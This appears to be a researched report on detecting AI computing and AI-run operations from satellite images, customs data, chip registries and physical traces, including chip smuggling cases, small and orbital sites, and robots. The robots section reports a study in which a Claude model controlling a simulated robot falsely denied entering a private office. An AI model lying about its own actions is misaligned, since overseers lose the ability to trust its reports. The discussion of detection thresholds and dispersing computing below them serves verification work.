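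If each truck stood at the loading dock for one hour of a ten-hour working day, an analyst who bought one satellite image every day would expect to see about 12 of the 116 trucks. These trucks would look the same as trucks bringing cable or furniture, and a large building site receives many more of those.

The equipment that powers and cools the chips is much easier to see. B200s in similar racks need 2.09 kW per chip. At that rate, the site would need 209 MW of IT power and 250 to 290 MW for the whole facility. B300s would need somewhat more.

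| Equipment for 100,000 chips | Approximate number | Usual place |
|---|---|---|
| Chip racks | 1,389 | Indoors |
| Air-cooled chillers, 2 MW each | 115 | Roof or ground outside |
| Backup generators, 3 MW each | Up to 100 | Outside |
| Substations like the 150 MW ones at Colossus 1 | 2 | Outside |
| Gas turbines, 26 MW each, if the site makes its own power | 10–12 | Outside |

A 2 MW chiller can be nearly as long as a truck trailer and usually travels alone, so the chillers need about as many trucks as the chips do. Once installed, they stay in view for years. A large transformer can weigh over 100 metric tons and needs a special trailer. Developers have often waited two years or more for large transformers and gas turbines, so they usually have to order this equipment well before the chips arrive. Watching the yard is therefore a better way for an outsider to tell whether a site is getting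 ready for chips than watching the loading dock.

### Two US prosecutions

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, a press release from December 2025, describes an investigation called Operation Gatekeeper. The Houston company Hao Global and its owner pleaded guilty to smuggling. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The evidence included false shipping papers and more than $50 million in wire transfers from China. The authorities seized more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

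The second case is much larger. In March 2026 the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced charges against three people over servers from a US manufacturer, which Epoch AI identifies as Supermicro. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that at least $510 million worth went on to China within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. The published evidence includes false company records, encrypted messages and warehouse security video.

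These were allegations when the department announced them, but one defendant, Ting-Wei Sun, pleaded guilty to four felonies on October 8 (Patel, 2026, *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*). Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, has pleaded not guilty, and his trial is due in March 2027.

Neither announcement mentions satellite or aerial images, or an informant, and neither explains what first alerted the investigators. The only cameras known to have mattered were inside a building, though the investigators may have used sources they did not disclose.

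In August 2026, prosecutors in Taiwan charged nine people, including an Nvidia manager, in a case involving 130 B300 servers, according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). US authorities then arrested the head of a California company over servers worth more than $300 million, according to Uko's *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison* (2026).

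Even the largest shipments are small by freight standards. A server with eight chips weighs about 140 kg, so a 20-ton truck could carry about 140 servers, or 1,120 chips. The table uses that figure. Its chip numbers for the Hao Global and Supermicro cases come from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

| Shipment | Chips | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|
| Taiwan case | 1,040 | 1 |
| Hao Global, chips believed to have reached China | 1,776 | 2 |
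| Supermicro case, spring 2025 ($510 million) | About 16,000 | 15 |
| Supermicro case, all purchases ($2.5 billion) | About 80,000 | 71 |

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers moved about 466,000 chips to China in 2024 and 2025. Those chips would fill about 416 trucks, or a little more than one every two days, and nobody could pick those trucks out from ordinary freight.

### Customs records that disagree

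Trade statistics can show hardware arriving in a country even when no one observes the deliveries. Tom's Hardware reports that Taiwan's exports of computer systems to Malaysia reached $1.87 billion in March 2025, up from $402 million a year earlier. The jump alone is not evidence of smuggling, because Malaysia was becoming a data center hub and buyers were hurrying to get ahead of a new US rule. That same month, Malaysia's trade minister said the United States had asked his country to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips, according to Fortune (2025).

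Comparing two countries' trade records is more informative. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarizes a September 2026 analysis in which China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over two years, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI calls the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but an innocent explanation here would have to account for a sixfold difference.

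Researchers can also look for individual shipments. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, used trade data to identify 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. That is less than 0.5% of the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian totals. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the trade, because it counted only chips that the documents named.

Evidence from sellers gives another rough estimate. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s at the end of 2024, though CNAS calls the data patchy and likely unreliable.

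Epoch AI estimated the scale of chip smuggling from evidence on chips leaving legal supply chains and on sales inside China. Its central estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents had reached China illegally by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing. The 90% confidence interval is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes unnoticed. Epoch AI allows for a detection rate between 10% and 80%.

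The chips are easier to find once they are running. Depending on the mix of chip models, 660,000 H100-equivalents would need 550 to 960 MW of IT power, three to six times as much as Huawei's site in Horinger. If the owners had put all the chips in one place, satellites would show one of the world's largest data centers, but chips spread over hundreds of buildings could be hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial computing.

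### A missing data center

In the Supermicro case, an outsider who knew the declared address could also have used images to check whether the buyer had a data center that could run the servers it was ordering. According to the indictment, as quoted by Epoch AI, the buyer lacked the capacity to store or use them. If half of the 80,000 chips were B200s and the rest were H100s or similar, running them would take about 140 MW of IT power. That would require a large data center, or several, with rows of cooling equipment outside.

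This test is better for ruling out a claim than for confirming it. A building with 20 MW of cooling can't be running 80,000 of these chips, but a building with 140 MW could still be half empty. The buyer might also say the servers are in storage or in rented space, and someone would have to visit or ask the landlord to check.

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, is a harder case. According to Bloomberg reporting quoted by Epoch AI, the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted equipment equal to about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The difference does not prove that any chips went to China. For any given type of chip, 136,000 would need about 1.6 times as much power as 86,000. That is slightly more than the usual error of Epoch AI's cooling method, so the method might just be able to show whether the sites could run all 136,000. Nvidia's staff could count the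 servers directly, which is far better evidence if the count is complete.

### A few factories

Chips are easiest to track before they leave the factory, because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten list the main ones:

| Step | Companies |
|---|---|
| Machines for printing the finest circuits | ASML |
| Advanced logic, the part that calculates | TSMC, for almost all of it |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron |
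| Advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory | TSMC, for most leading AI chips |

Each step can be checked against the others. Nvidia's Blackwell chip combines two large pieces of logic with eight stacks of memory, so a million chips need eight million stacks. If the memory makers' sales records showed ten million stacks going to Nvidia for these chips, an inspector would have to account for the extra two million. They might be spares, rejects or stock for later, but they could also be in undeclared chips.

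Koopmanschap and Barten propose following every new AI chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation in a monitored building. They think this would be technically enough to control new chips, since governments could halt production at a handful of factories if tracking failed. They do not assess the legal, commercial and political obstacles, which may well be harder to overcome. Tracking new chips would also not find the millions already sold.

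China's own production is the main gap in a system centered on TSMC. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, increasingly with logic and memory from Chinese factories. Those chips would amount to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. That is still about as much computing as several sites the size of Horinger could hold. An image of a chip factory would show that it existed and perhaps that it was expanding, but not how many working AI chips it produced.

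### Who owns the chips

Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten report that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips (78%) can be traced to the company that owns them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to Chinese customers and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. They think further research could trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

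These figures are probably in H100-equivalents rather than physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) says that Google's 5 million H100-equivalents are roughly 25% of the world total, which makes the total about 20 million. It also puts Chinese companies' share of the world's AI computing capacity at just over 5%, and 1.12 million is 5.5% of 20.2 million. 1.12 million would be too low for a count of physical chips, because Huawei alone made about 800,000 in 2025 and Chinese buyers had also imported almost $18 billion worth of Nvidia's H20s.

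Epoch AI has since corrected the data. According to its changelog for April 15, 2026, a mistake had added around 1 million H100-equivalents to the "Other" category. If Koopmanschap and Barten used the earlier version, their 3.36 million should be closer to 2.4 million. Two weeks later Epoch AI added its estimate of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, a newer database, estimates where chips are rather than who owns them. It uses customs records and production data to estimate that 72% of AI computing capacity since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China.

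Neither database shows who is using the chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* attributes rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, not to the tenant. Hardware also goes into use weeks or months after delivery, so a sales record can't show when a site starts running.

### Checking where a chip is

A chip registry would list each chip's serial number, owner and address, and would need an update whenever a chip moved. Koopmanschap and Barten compare eight proposals for international AI agreements, none of which is in force, and find that seven include a registry of chip locations.

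A location check could test the registry's entries from a distance. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server times the exchange. Because no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply shows that the chip is nearby. Suppose that the server is in Singapore and that the registry lists the chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km away. Light in a straight optical fiber would take about 3 ms to go there and back, but about 44 ms for a chip in Beijing, 4,480 km away:

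2 × 310 km ÷ 204,000 km per second ≈ 3 ms

2 × 4,480 km ÷ 204,000 km per second ≈ 44 ms

A reply after 6 ms would rule out Beijing, even if the signal had traveled at the speed of light in a vacuum, but a reply after 50 ms would prove little, because a slow network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. The check also works only if the chip's key stays secret and the chip is online when the server contacts it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that security features built into chips still have unsolved technical problems, and that insecure chips might have to be replaced.

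The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the U.S. Congress in May 2025, proposed requiring location checks on exported AI chips. Export licenses instead control a shipment before it leaves. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* reported on December 1, 2026, that the Commerce Department would require licenses for advanced chips going to five more countries, except for companies headquartered in the United States. In September, C4ADS was still calling for meaningful checks on buyers after a sale.

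Timing-based location checks and satellite images could make up for each other's weaknesses. A timing check accurate to a few hundred kilometers can't identify a building, but an image can show whether the registered address has a data center with enough cooling for the chips listed there. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* treats satellite images as a less robust supplement to devices on or beside the chips and to interviews and whistleblowers. But unlike timing checks, images also work for buildings full of chips that were never registered or can't respond.

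## Small computing sites and computing in orbit

Satellite images can help check an address in a chip registry only if the building there looks like a data center, and a small site may not. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how the signs of a data center weaken as a site shrinks from 10,000 H100-equivalents to 1,000 and then to 100. An AI-run organization could plausibly own a site of any of these sizes. Even the smallest could run about 140 agents as busy as Bottleneck's agent was in July.

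### From cooling towers to a container

| | 10,000 H100-equivalents | 1,000 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | About 10 MW | About 1 MW | About 0.1 MW |
| Nvidia racks of 72 B200 chips | 55 | 6 | 1, about half full |
| Cooling equipment | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Air-cooled chillers | Two to six ordinary air-conditioning units |
| Building | About 2,000 square meters | Small or mid-size commercial building | 12-meter container |
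| Buildings with similar equipment | Mostly much larger ones | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets, offices | 43% of US commercial buildings |
| Data centers worldwide at least this large | 335–1,325 | Somewhere between the other two counts | 10,000–30,000 |

The largest of these sites can be recognized by a mismatch between their cooling and their size. Among US commercial buildings, 43% of those over 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with only 3% of smaller ones. But the United States had about 5.9 million commercial buildings in 2018, nearly all of them below that size, so roughly 175,000 smaller buildings have a tower. An analyst therefore has to judge how big the towers are. Koopmanschap and Barten expect tall rows standing on the ground, unlike the small units on some roofs. The row could be short, though, because a large tower fan can remove roughly 7 to 15 MW of heat,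 so one or two might be enough.

A 1 MW site may need only one air-cooled chiller and a spare. Only 3% of US commercial buildings have central chillers, but those buildings contain 19% of the floor space, so a chiller behind a mid-size building is not unusual. A 0.1 MW site has no distinctive visible features, since about 2.5 million US commercial buildings have air-conditioning units like those on the container.

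Electricity records are similarly less useful for identifying smaller sites. A steady load of 10 MW narrows the possibilities to a few kinds of site, including smelters and paper mills, but a steady load of 0.1 MW could also be a cold-storage warehouse or a telephone exchange. The worldwide counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low. All these comparisons assume that nobody is trying to hide the site, which would make it harder to find at any size.

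Small sites can still do work that governments might want to control. The treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues proposed would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s, which fit in two servers and draw about 23 kW. It would also ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. If a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents ran at 40% of its peak speed, it would reach that limit in about two weeks:

1,000 × 1.979 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 ≈ 7.9 × 10¹⁷ operations per second

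10²⁴ ÷ (7.9 × 10¹⁷) ≈ 1.3 million seconds, or 15 days

### Four missed data centers

The detection floor of 10 MW comes largely from one test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that identifies data centers in images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW. One of the smallest was a university cluster.

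Four misses are weak evidence about small sites in general. A program that could find half of small sites would still miss all four about 6% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the smallest site this classifier can detect could be anywhere in that range.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites above 10 MW. If there were only ten, finding all of them would be consistent with a true miss rate as high as 26%. With 30 sites, the limit would be about 10%.

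They also don't report how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center. That rate could decide whether the method is usable for searching a whole country. A program that wrongly flagged 1% of US commercial buildings would produce about 59,000 false alarms, far more than the number of large data centers in the world. Scher and Thiergart expect satellites to have trouble telling data centers from other industrial buildings, and think they are unlikely to show which data centers are for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellites as a first filter, then confirming each candidate with other evidence.

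They caution that the 10,000 figure is not necessarily the smallest size anyone could detect, because a single open study can only show that detection is possible at that size. More effort might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have unpublished methods. For example, sensors near a building can pick up the vibration of its fans and compressors, although someone has to suspect the building first.

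### The missing half of Epoch AI's database

Most of the computing that outsiders haven't located is probably at sites large enough to detect. When Epoch AI launched its database in November 2025, it covered 13 US sites with about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100-equivalents then delivered worldwide, a share Epoch AI put at about 15%. By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and an estimated 44%. Epoch AI's estimate for December 3 was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Much of the increase came from analysts studying more sites, so it doesn't mean that data centers have become easier to see.

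The sites now in the database number 96 and have 15.1 GW of IT power between them, according to Epoch AI. If the missing computing needs about as much power per chip, its size follows from the coverage estimate:

15.1 GW × 54 ÷ 46 ≈ 18 GW

The ends of the confidence interval give anything from 4 to 35 GW.

Epoch AI's rules exclude some sites. It looks mainly for data centers that opened in 2024 or later, and its *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* gives the threshold for inclusion as roughly 100 MW of IT power when the site is complete, with a lower threshold outside the United States. Epoch AI also misses some obscure sites because it has found no news report or permit for them.

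China explains only a small part of the gap. Globaia's *The Build-out*, a visualization of Epoch AI's data, counts three Chinese sites among the 86 and attributes the low number to the limits of open sources. But only about 10% of the AI computing sold since 2022 is in China, so even a database with no Chinese sites could cover 90%. Old chips can't account for much either. If sales of computing have grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, chips sold before then make up at most about 6% of today's total.

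That leaves newer chips in smaller sites, in older buildings, and in large sites that nobody has confirmed. It would take about 350 sites of 50 MW each to make up 18 GW, and analysts could probably recognize most of them from their cooling equipment. If the sites averaged 5 MW, there would be about 3,500, and image searches might miss nearly all of them.

### More work from each megawatt

The detection floor is really a limit on power, because analysts look for cooling equipment. As chips improve, more computing fits below it.

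| Chips | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 10 MW of IT power |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1.45 kW | 6,900 |
| B200 in GB200 racks | 0.83 kW | 12,000 |
| Google's chips in Omaha's third building (2026) | 0.71 kW | 14,000 |
| Google's chips in Omaha's fifth building (projected, 2028) | 0.20 kW | 51,000 |

The last row is only a forecast, and the general trend is slower. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40% more energy-efficient each year. At that rate, the amount of computing that fits below the floor would double about every two years.

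Measuring computing capacity in H100-equivalents may understate the growth in how much agent work each megawatt can support. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. If energy efficiency also rose by 40%, each megawatt could do about 2.5 times as much agent work as a year earlier.

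Models of a given size are also getting better. *Epoch AI's top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* found that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less on several benchmarks. Such a card draws about half a kilowatt and fits in a home computer. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported a lag of four months for open-weight models of any size, though the largest need much more than one card.

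In *Intelligence per watt*, Tunguz reports an attempt to measure the combined effect of better models and better chips on local machines. Performance per watt rose 5.3-fold from 2023 to 2025, with better models contributing a factor of 3.1 and better chips a factor of 1.7. Local models matched cloud models on 71.3% of queries in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. But Tunguz notes that long, many-step reasoning still needs the cloud, and running a business involves a lot of such reasoning.

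Prices have fallen much faster than energy use. Epoch AI estimates that the price of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. These figures also reflect competition and cheaper hardware, so they are a poor guide to how quickly a site's cooling equipment could shrink.

### A hundred small sites

An organization could also divide its computing among small sites. A hundred sites of 1 MW could do roughly the work of one 100 MW data center, and each would be well below the detection floor. Agents can easily run in different cities because they rarely need to exchange much data with one another.

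Training one model across many sites is harder, because the chips have to keep combining what they have learned. Suppose that a model has a trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what it has learned, and that each takes two bytes. Sending a full set of updates over a connection of 100 gigabits per second would take:

2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 160 seconds

If the sites had to exchange updates after every training step, which might last a few seconds, the chips would spend nearly all their time waiting. If they could exchange updates once an hour, the chips would wait less than 5% of the time. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that training methods that need less communication could make smaller sites sufficient. There is little public data on how much companies already divide training this way.

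Ostrovsky, in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, expects companies to link sites for the opposite reason. Training a leading model could need 10 GW by the end of the decade, more than the largest US power plant can supply (roughly 7 GW), so a company might connect several data centers by optical fiber. Each data center would be enormous and easy to see.

Small sites also cost more to run. Tunguz estimates that cloud hardware has a 40% energy advantage because data centers can process many users' requests together. A hundred sites also need a hundred leases and power connections, each of which creates records that an investigator could find.

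### Growth in total computing

Efficiency would shrink the industry's footprint only if demand stood still. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* finds that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. With a 40% annual gain in energy efficiency, each year's new chips still need more power than the last year's:

2.5 ÷ 1.4 ≈ 1.8 times as much

Ostrovsky likewise concludes that larger models and rising demand outweigh the savings. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts a shortage if current trends continue, particularly for the long tasks that agents do. In a shortage, other customers would quickly use any computing that one organization saved.

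Much of the new power is going into very large sites, and the capacity of the largest site has been doubling every ten months. The five largest sites in Epoch AI's database have 3.9 GW of IT power, about a quarter of the total for all 96 sites. Five sites should each exceed 1.5 GW by the end of 2028. The share of the world's AI computing in visible buildings may therefore hold steady or rise.

A single organization that needs 10 MW today, however, would need only 1 MW in less than three years if its workload stayed the same and performance per watt rose 5.3-fold every two years. To keep the same physical footprint, it would have to increase its workload 2.3-fold every year.

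### Plans for data centers in orbit

Some companies want to put AI chips on satellites to avoid the problems of land and power on Earth. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026) and *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) describe the main projects.

| Project | Status or plan |
|---|---|
| Three-Body Computing Constellation (China) | 12 satellites in operation, which have run Alibaba's Qwen3 model |
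| Project Suncatcher (Google) | Announced in November 2025, with launches as early as 2027 |
| SpaceX | Application in early 2026 for up to one million satellites |
| Blue Origin | Application for 51,600 satellites |

Computing in orbit is attractive because of the sunlight. Some orbits follow the line between day and night, so a satellite in one is almost always in the sun. A solar panel there produces three to five times as much energy as the same panel at a good site on the ground, and it needs no batteries for the night.

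The main obstacle to computing in orbit is launch cost, which Forethought put at about $1,500 per kilogram in early 2026. It estimates that orbital data centers could match the cost of those on Earth at around $100 per kilogram. SpaceX would have to fly each Starship rocket about ten times to reach that price, and had not yet reused the upper stage. Forethought doubts that orbit will hold a meaningful share of AI computing before 2030, but thinks it could take much of the new computing during the 2030s. Its slow scenario has about 1,095 launches in 2031 carrying 4 GW of computing, or 3.7 MW per launch.

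### Radiators and solar panels

A satellite has no air or water to carry its heat away, so it has to radiate all of it. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) proposes small computing units, each with a 5 kg radiator of about 2 by 3 meters that gets rid of 2 kW. At that rate, 10 MW would need:

10,000 kW ÷ 2 kW × 6 square meters = 30,000 square meters

The solar panels would be about as large as the radiators. Sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,361 watts per square meter, so panels that convert 25% of it to electricity produce about 340 watts per square meter. Panels producing 10 MW would cover 29,000 square meters. A site that fits in a 2,000-square-meter building on Earth would therefore need about 30 times that area of panels and radiators in orbit.

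The radiator design may be optimistic. It works out to 400 watts per kilogram, while Forethought expects 170 to 360 for a complete cooling system. Forethought also notes that nobody has used radiators this light on the scale of a data center, but still thinks cooling would be only 2% to 5% of the total cost.

Satellites are also much easier to track than small buildings. People can watch a launch from miles away, and the US Space Force publishes the orbits of most objects more than about 10 cm across. Companies have to apply for licenses to use radio frequencies, which is why SpaceX's and Blue Origin's plans are public. An outsider who measured a satellite's solar panels could estimate its maximum power. If the panels' efficiency were between 20% and 30%, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 1.5, about as much as one based on cooling equipment on the ground.

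### Chips at work or idle

How heavily a satellite is used is harder to measure than its size. In steady sunlight, it has to radiate nearly all the energy it absorbs, whether or not its chips are working. When the chips are idle, the panels turn less sunlight into electricity and become hotter, so more of the heat leaves from the panels and less through the radiators. A thermal camera that could distinguish the radiators from the panels might therefore show whether the chips were busy.

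*Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) describes a proposed 16 MW satellite made of thousands of panels, each with solar cells on one side, a radiator on the other and chips in between. Heat from the cells and the chips would leave through the same surfaces, so the panels would be about equally warm whether or not the chips were running, and a sensor could not use their temperature to tell the difference.

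Outsiders could reasonably guess what type of work an orbital data center does. Forethought expects early ones mostly to run finished models, because training needs much more communication than the slow connections between satellites would allow. The satellites' users would be as hard to identify as any other data center tenants.

Even the amount of working hardware would become uncertain as a satellite aged, because nobody could replace failed chips. Forethought assumes that a satellite would lose about 9% of its computing capacity each year. At that rate, about 62% would be left after five years, but the solar panels would still be their full size.

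## Robots, factories and shipping

An AI-run organization might fit its computers into a container or rent computing in someone else's building, but if it makes or moves goods, it also needs machines, factories and vehicles. So far AI managers have mostly hired people for physical work, as the one running the café in Stockholm did. Robots could replace these workers. How much an outsider would see depends on how capable the robots are and even more on what they produce.

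### What robots can do

In November 2026 Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5, a model that turns camera images and instructions into movements. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, calls it the company's most capable model of this kind. According to *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 凤凰网科技, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoid ran the model in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany. The robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line needed them, with a 96% success rate. A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands.

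Google did not disclose the number of attempts, how long they took or how fast the line was moving, so the figure is hard to interpret. If 96% is the rate for a single bracket and the errors are independent, a container of 20 brackets would be entirely right only 44% of the time:

0.96²⁰ ≈ 0.44

Success rates were lower on other tasks. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) reports 93% for closing a toolbox, 75% for taking down a hanging mug and 52% for sweeping rubbish into a dustpan. The previous model had never succeeded at closing the toolbox or sweeping up the rubbish.

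General-purpose language models can control robots too. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which models controlled a simulated Unitree G1, a small Chinese humanoid with 29 joints. For each of ten tasks, a model had five practice attempts and could keep the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts in new rooms. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts and Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra succeeded every time at fitting a part onto a cart on a conveyor, but no model got any laundry into the washing machine, and all the models together got only five dishes into the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts. Rigid parts in predictable places are easier to handle, which favors factories over homes.

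The results also depend on how a model is connected to the robot. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT Astra ready-made skills, such as walking, picking things up and opening drawers, and a real G1 then tidied a kitchen that was new to it. Robots can also learn a skill from people. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* interviews a robotics expert who had designed tasks to be too hard for robots, including inserting a key and spreading peanut butter. Robots managed them within months, after people had demonstrated each task hundreds of times by remote control.

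A robot's own account of its work may be unreliable. Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, put Claude models in charge of a simulated robot. In 62 of 100 runs, Claude Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so the rate is weak evidence about ordinary use. Even so, a door sensor would give an investigator better evidence of where a robot had been than the robot's own account.

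### Warehouses and trucks

Most robots now at work are much simpler than humanoids. Amazon said in July 2025 that it had deployed a million robots across more than 300 buildings, an average of about 3,300 per building. Many are low machines that carry shelves across a warehouse floor.

Humanoid robots are still rare. New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Robotics Leaderboard Tracker (2026)*, a market research page, reports that Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 plastic totes in a warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. It also says that the Figure 02 robot logged 1,250 hours at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and contributed to 30,000 cars. That averages two and a half minutes of robot time per car, a small part of building one.

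All of these robots work under a roof. Even outdoors, a humanoid would cover one or two pixels in the sharpest commercial images, the same as a person.

Remote sensors can't easily tell that a truck has no driver, though the truck itself is easy to see. Aurora, an American company, began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in May 2025, and by that October its trucks had covered 100,000 miles without a driver. One busy long-haul truck covers about that distance in a year.

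An outsider might notice that driverless trucks keep moving for longer. US rules limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel before a 10-hour break. A driverless truck that ran 20 hours a day could do the work of nearly two ordinary ones, and it wouldn't spend the night at a rest stop. If an analyst estimated a region's freight from the number of parked trucks, a switch to driverless trucks would look like a drop in freight.

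Counting moving trucks avoids this error, and free images are just good enough for it. Sentinel-2 records its blue, green and red images one after another over about a second. A truck traveling at 90 km per hour moves 25 meters in that time, or two and a half pixels, so it appears as a colored streak on the road, like the ghosts around the fans at Horinger. The method works best for large trucks on open highways in clear weather, and the satellite passes at only one time of day.

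### A phone factory with the lights out

A lights-out factory is one that can run without people on the production floor, so nobody needs the lights. In 2024, the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi opened one of the best-known examples, in Beijing's Changping district. Xiaomi's founder, Lei Jun, said it could run around the clock without production workers. The factory has about 81,000 square meters of space and a stated capacity of 10 million phones a year.

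The claims are less clear than they sound. Press reports said that the factory could make one phone every second. At that speed it would need only about 116 days to make 10 million:

10,000,000 seconds ÷ 86,400 seconds per day ≈ 116 days

Either the lines run for about eight hours a day on average, or one phone per second is a peak speed they don't sustain. Xiaomi claimed full automation only for "key processes", so people may do other steps. Someone still has to repair the machines, bring in new models and deal with faulty phones. The factory is highly automated, but the published figures don't show how many people work there.

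An outsider could look for several physical signs of the factory's activity. The table gives rough estimates based on the assumptions shown.

| Trace | Estimate at full output | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Trucks carrying phones out | About 5 a week | 0.5 kg per boxed phone, 20 tons per truck |
| Trucks bringing parts in | At least 5 a week | Parts and packaging weigh as much as the finished boxes |
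| Stock yard | None | Phones and their parts stay indoors |
| Power and heat | About 8 MW | 100 watts per square meter |
| Electricity saved by turning off the lights | 0.8 MW | 10 watts per square meter |

Ten trucks a week are easy to miss, and an office park might receive more. Phones are hard to track because they are so valuable for their weight. A car plant that made 300,000 cars a year and shipped eight on each carrier would send out more than 100 carriers a day. Its unsold cars would stand in a lot, where each would cover about 15 by 6 pixels in a 30 cm image. A robot-run car plant would therefore be much easier to follow than an equally automated phone plant.

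The power estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two, because it depends on the machinery and on how much filtered air the factory needs. Even so, the factory gives off little heat per square meter. A 10 MW computing site in a 2,000-square-meter building gives off about 5,000 watts per square meter, 50 times as much. A thermal image might show the factory's ventilation equipment, but the factory would be hard to distinguish from any other large plant.

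Satellites can't detect that the production floor is dark, because the roof would block its light even if the lamps were on. Street lamps and loading docks may stay lit for drivers and guards. One pixel of NASA's night-light data covers 250,000 square meters, three times the factory's floor space, so it would also include light from neighboring sites.

Parked cars are also an unreliable sign of how many people work at a factory. Many Chinese factory workers live in dormitories or come by company bus, so a nearly empty parking lot is normal even at a plant with thousands of employees. Dormitories and bus traffic would be better evidence, and payroll records would be better than either.

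### Counting cars and measuring light

Parking lots have proved more useful in American retail. Katona, Painter, Patatoukas and Zeng, in *On the Capital Market Consequences of Big Data*, used satellite counts of cars outside about 67,000 stores belonging to 44 US retailers. They compared each retailer's quarterly count with the count a year earlier. An investor who bought shares in the retailers with the fastest growth in cars, and bet against those with the slowest, would have gained 4% to 5% in the three days around the announcement of quarterly results. The counts evidently contained information about sales that share prices did not yet reflect.

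Night lights can help track the economic activity of whole countries. Henderson, Storeygard and Weil (2012), in *Measuring Economic Growth from Outer Space*, compared changes in light with official economic growth in 188 countries from 1992 to 2008. On average, a 10% increase in light went with an increase of about 3% in national output. The relationship is loose for any one country in any one year, but light data help where official statistics are poor.

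Both measures detect people indirectly, since the cars belong to customers or staff and most outdoor lights are there to help people see. If a store switched to robot deliveries, its sales could rise while its parking lot emptied. If a factory replaced its night shift with machines, it could double its output without adding any lights.

Autocracies' official growth figures rise faster than expected from the countries' night lights, and Martinez inferred from this that autocracies exaggerate their growth. A country whose growth came from robots might show the same gap with honest statistics, and could be falsely accused of exaggerating.

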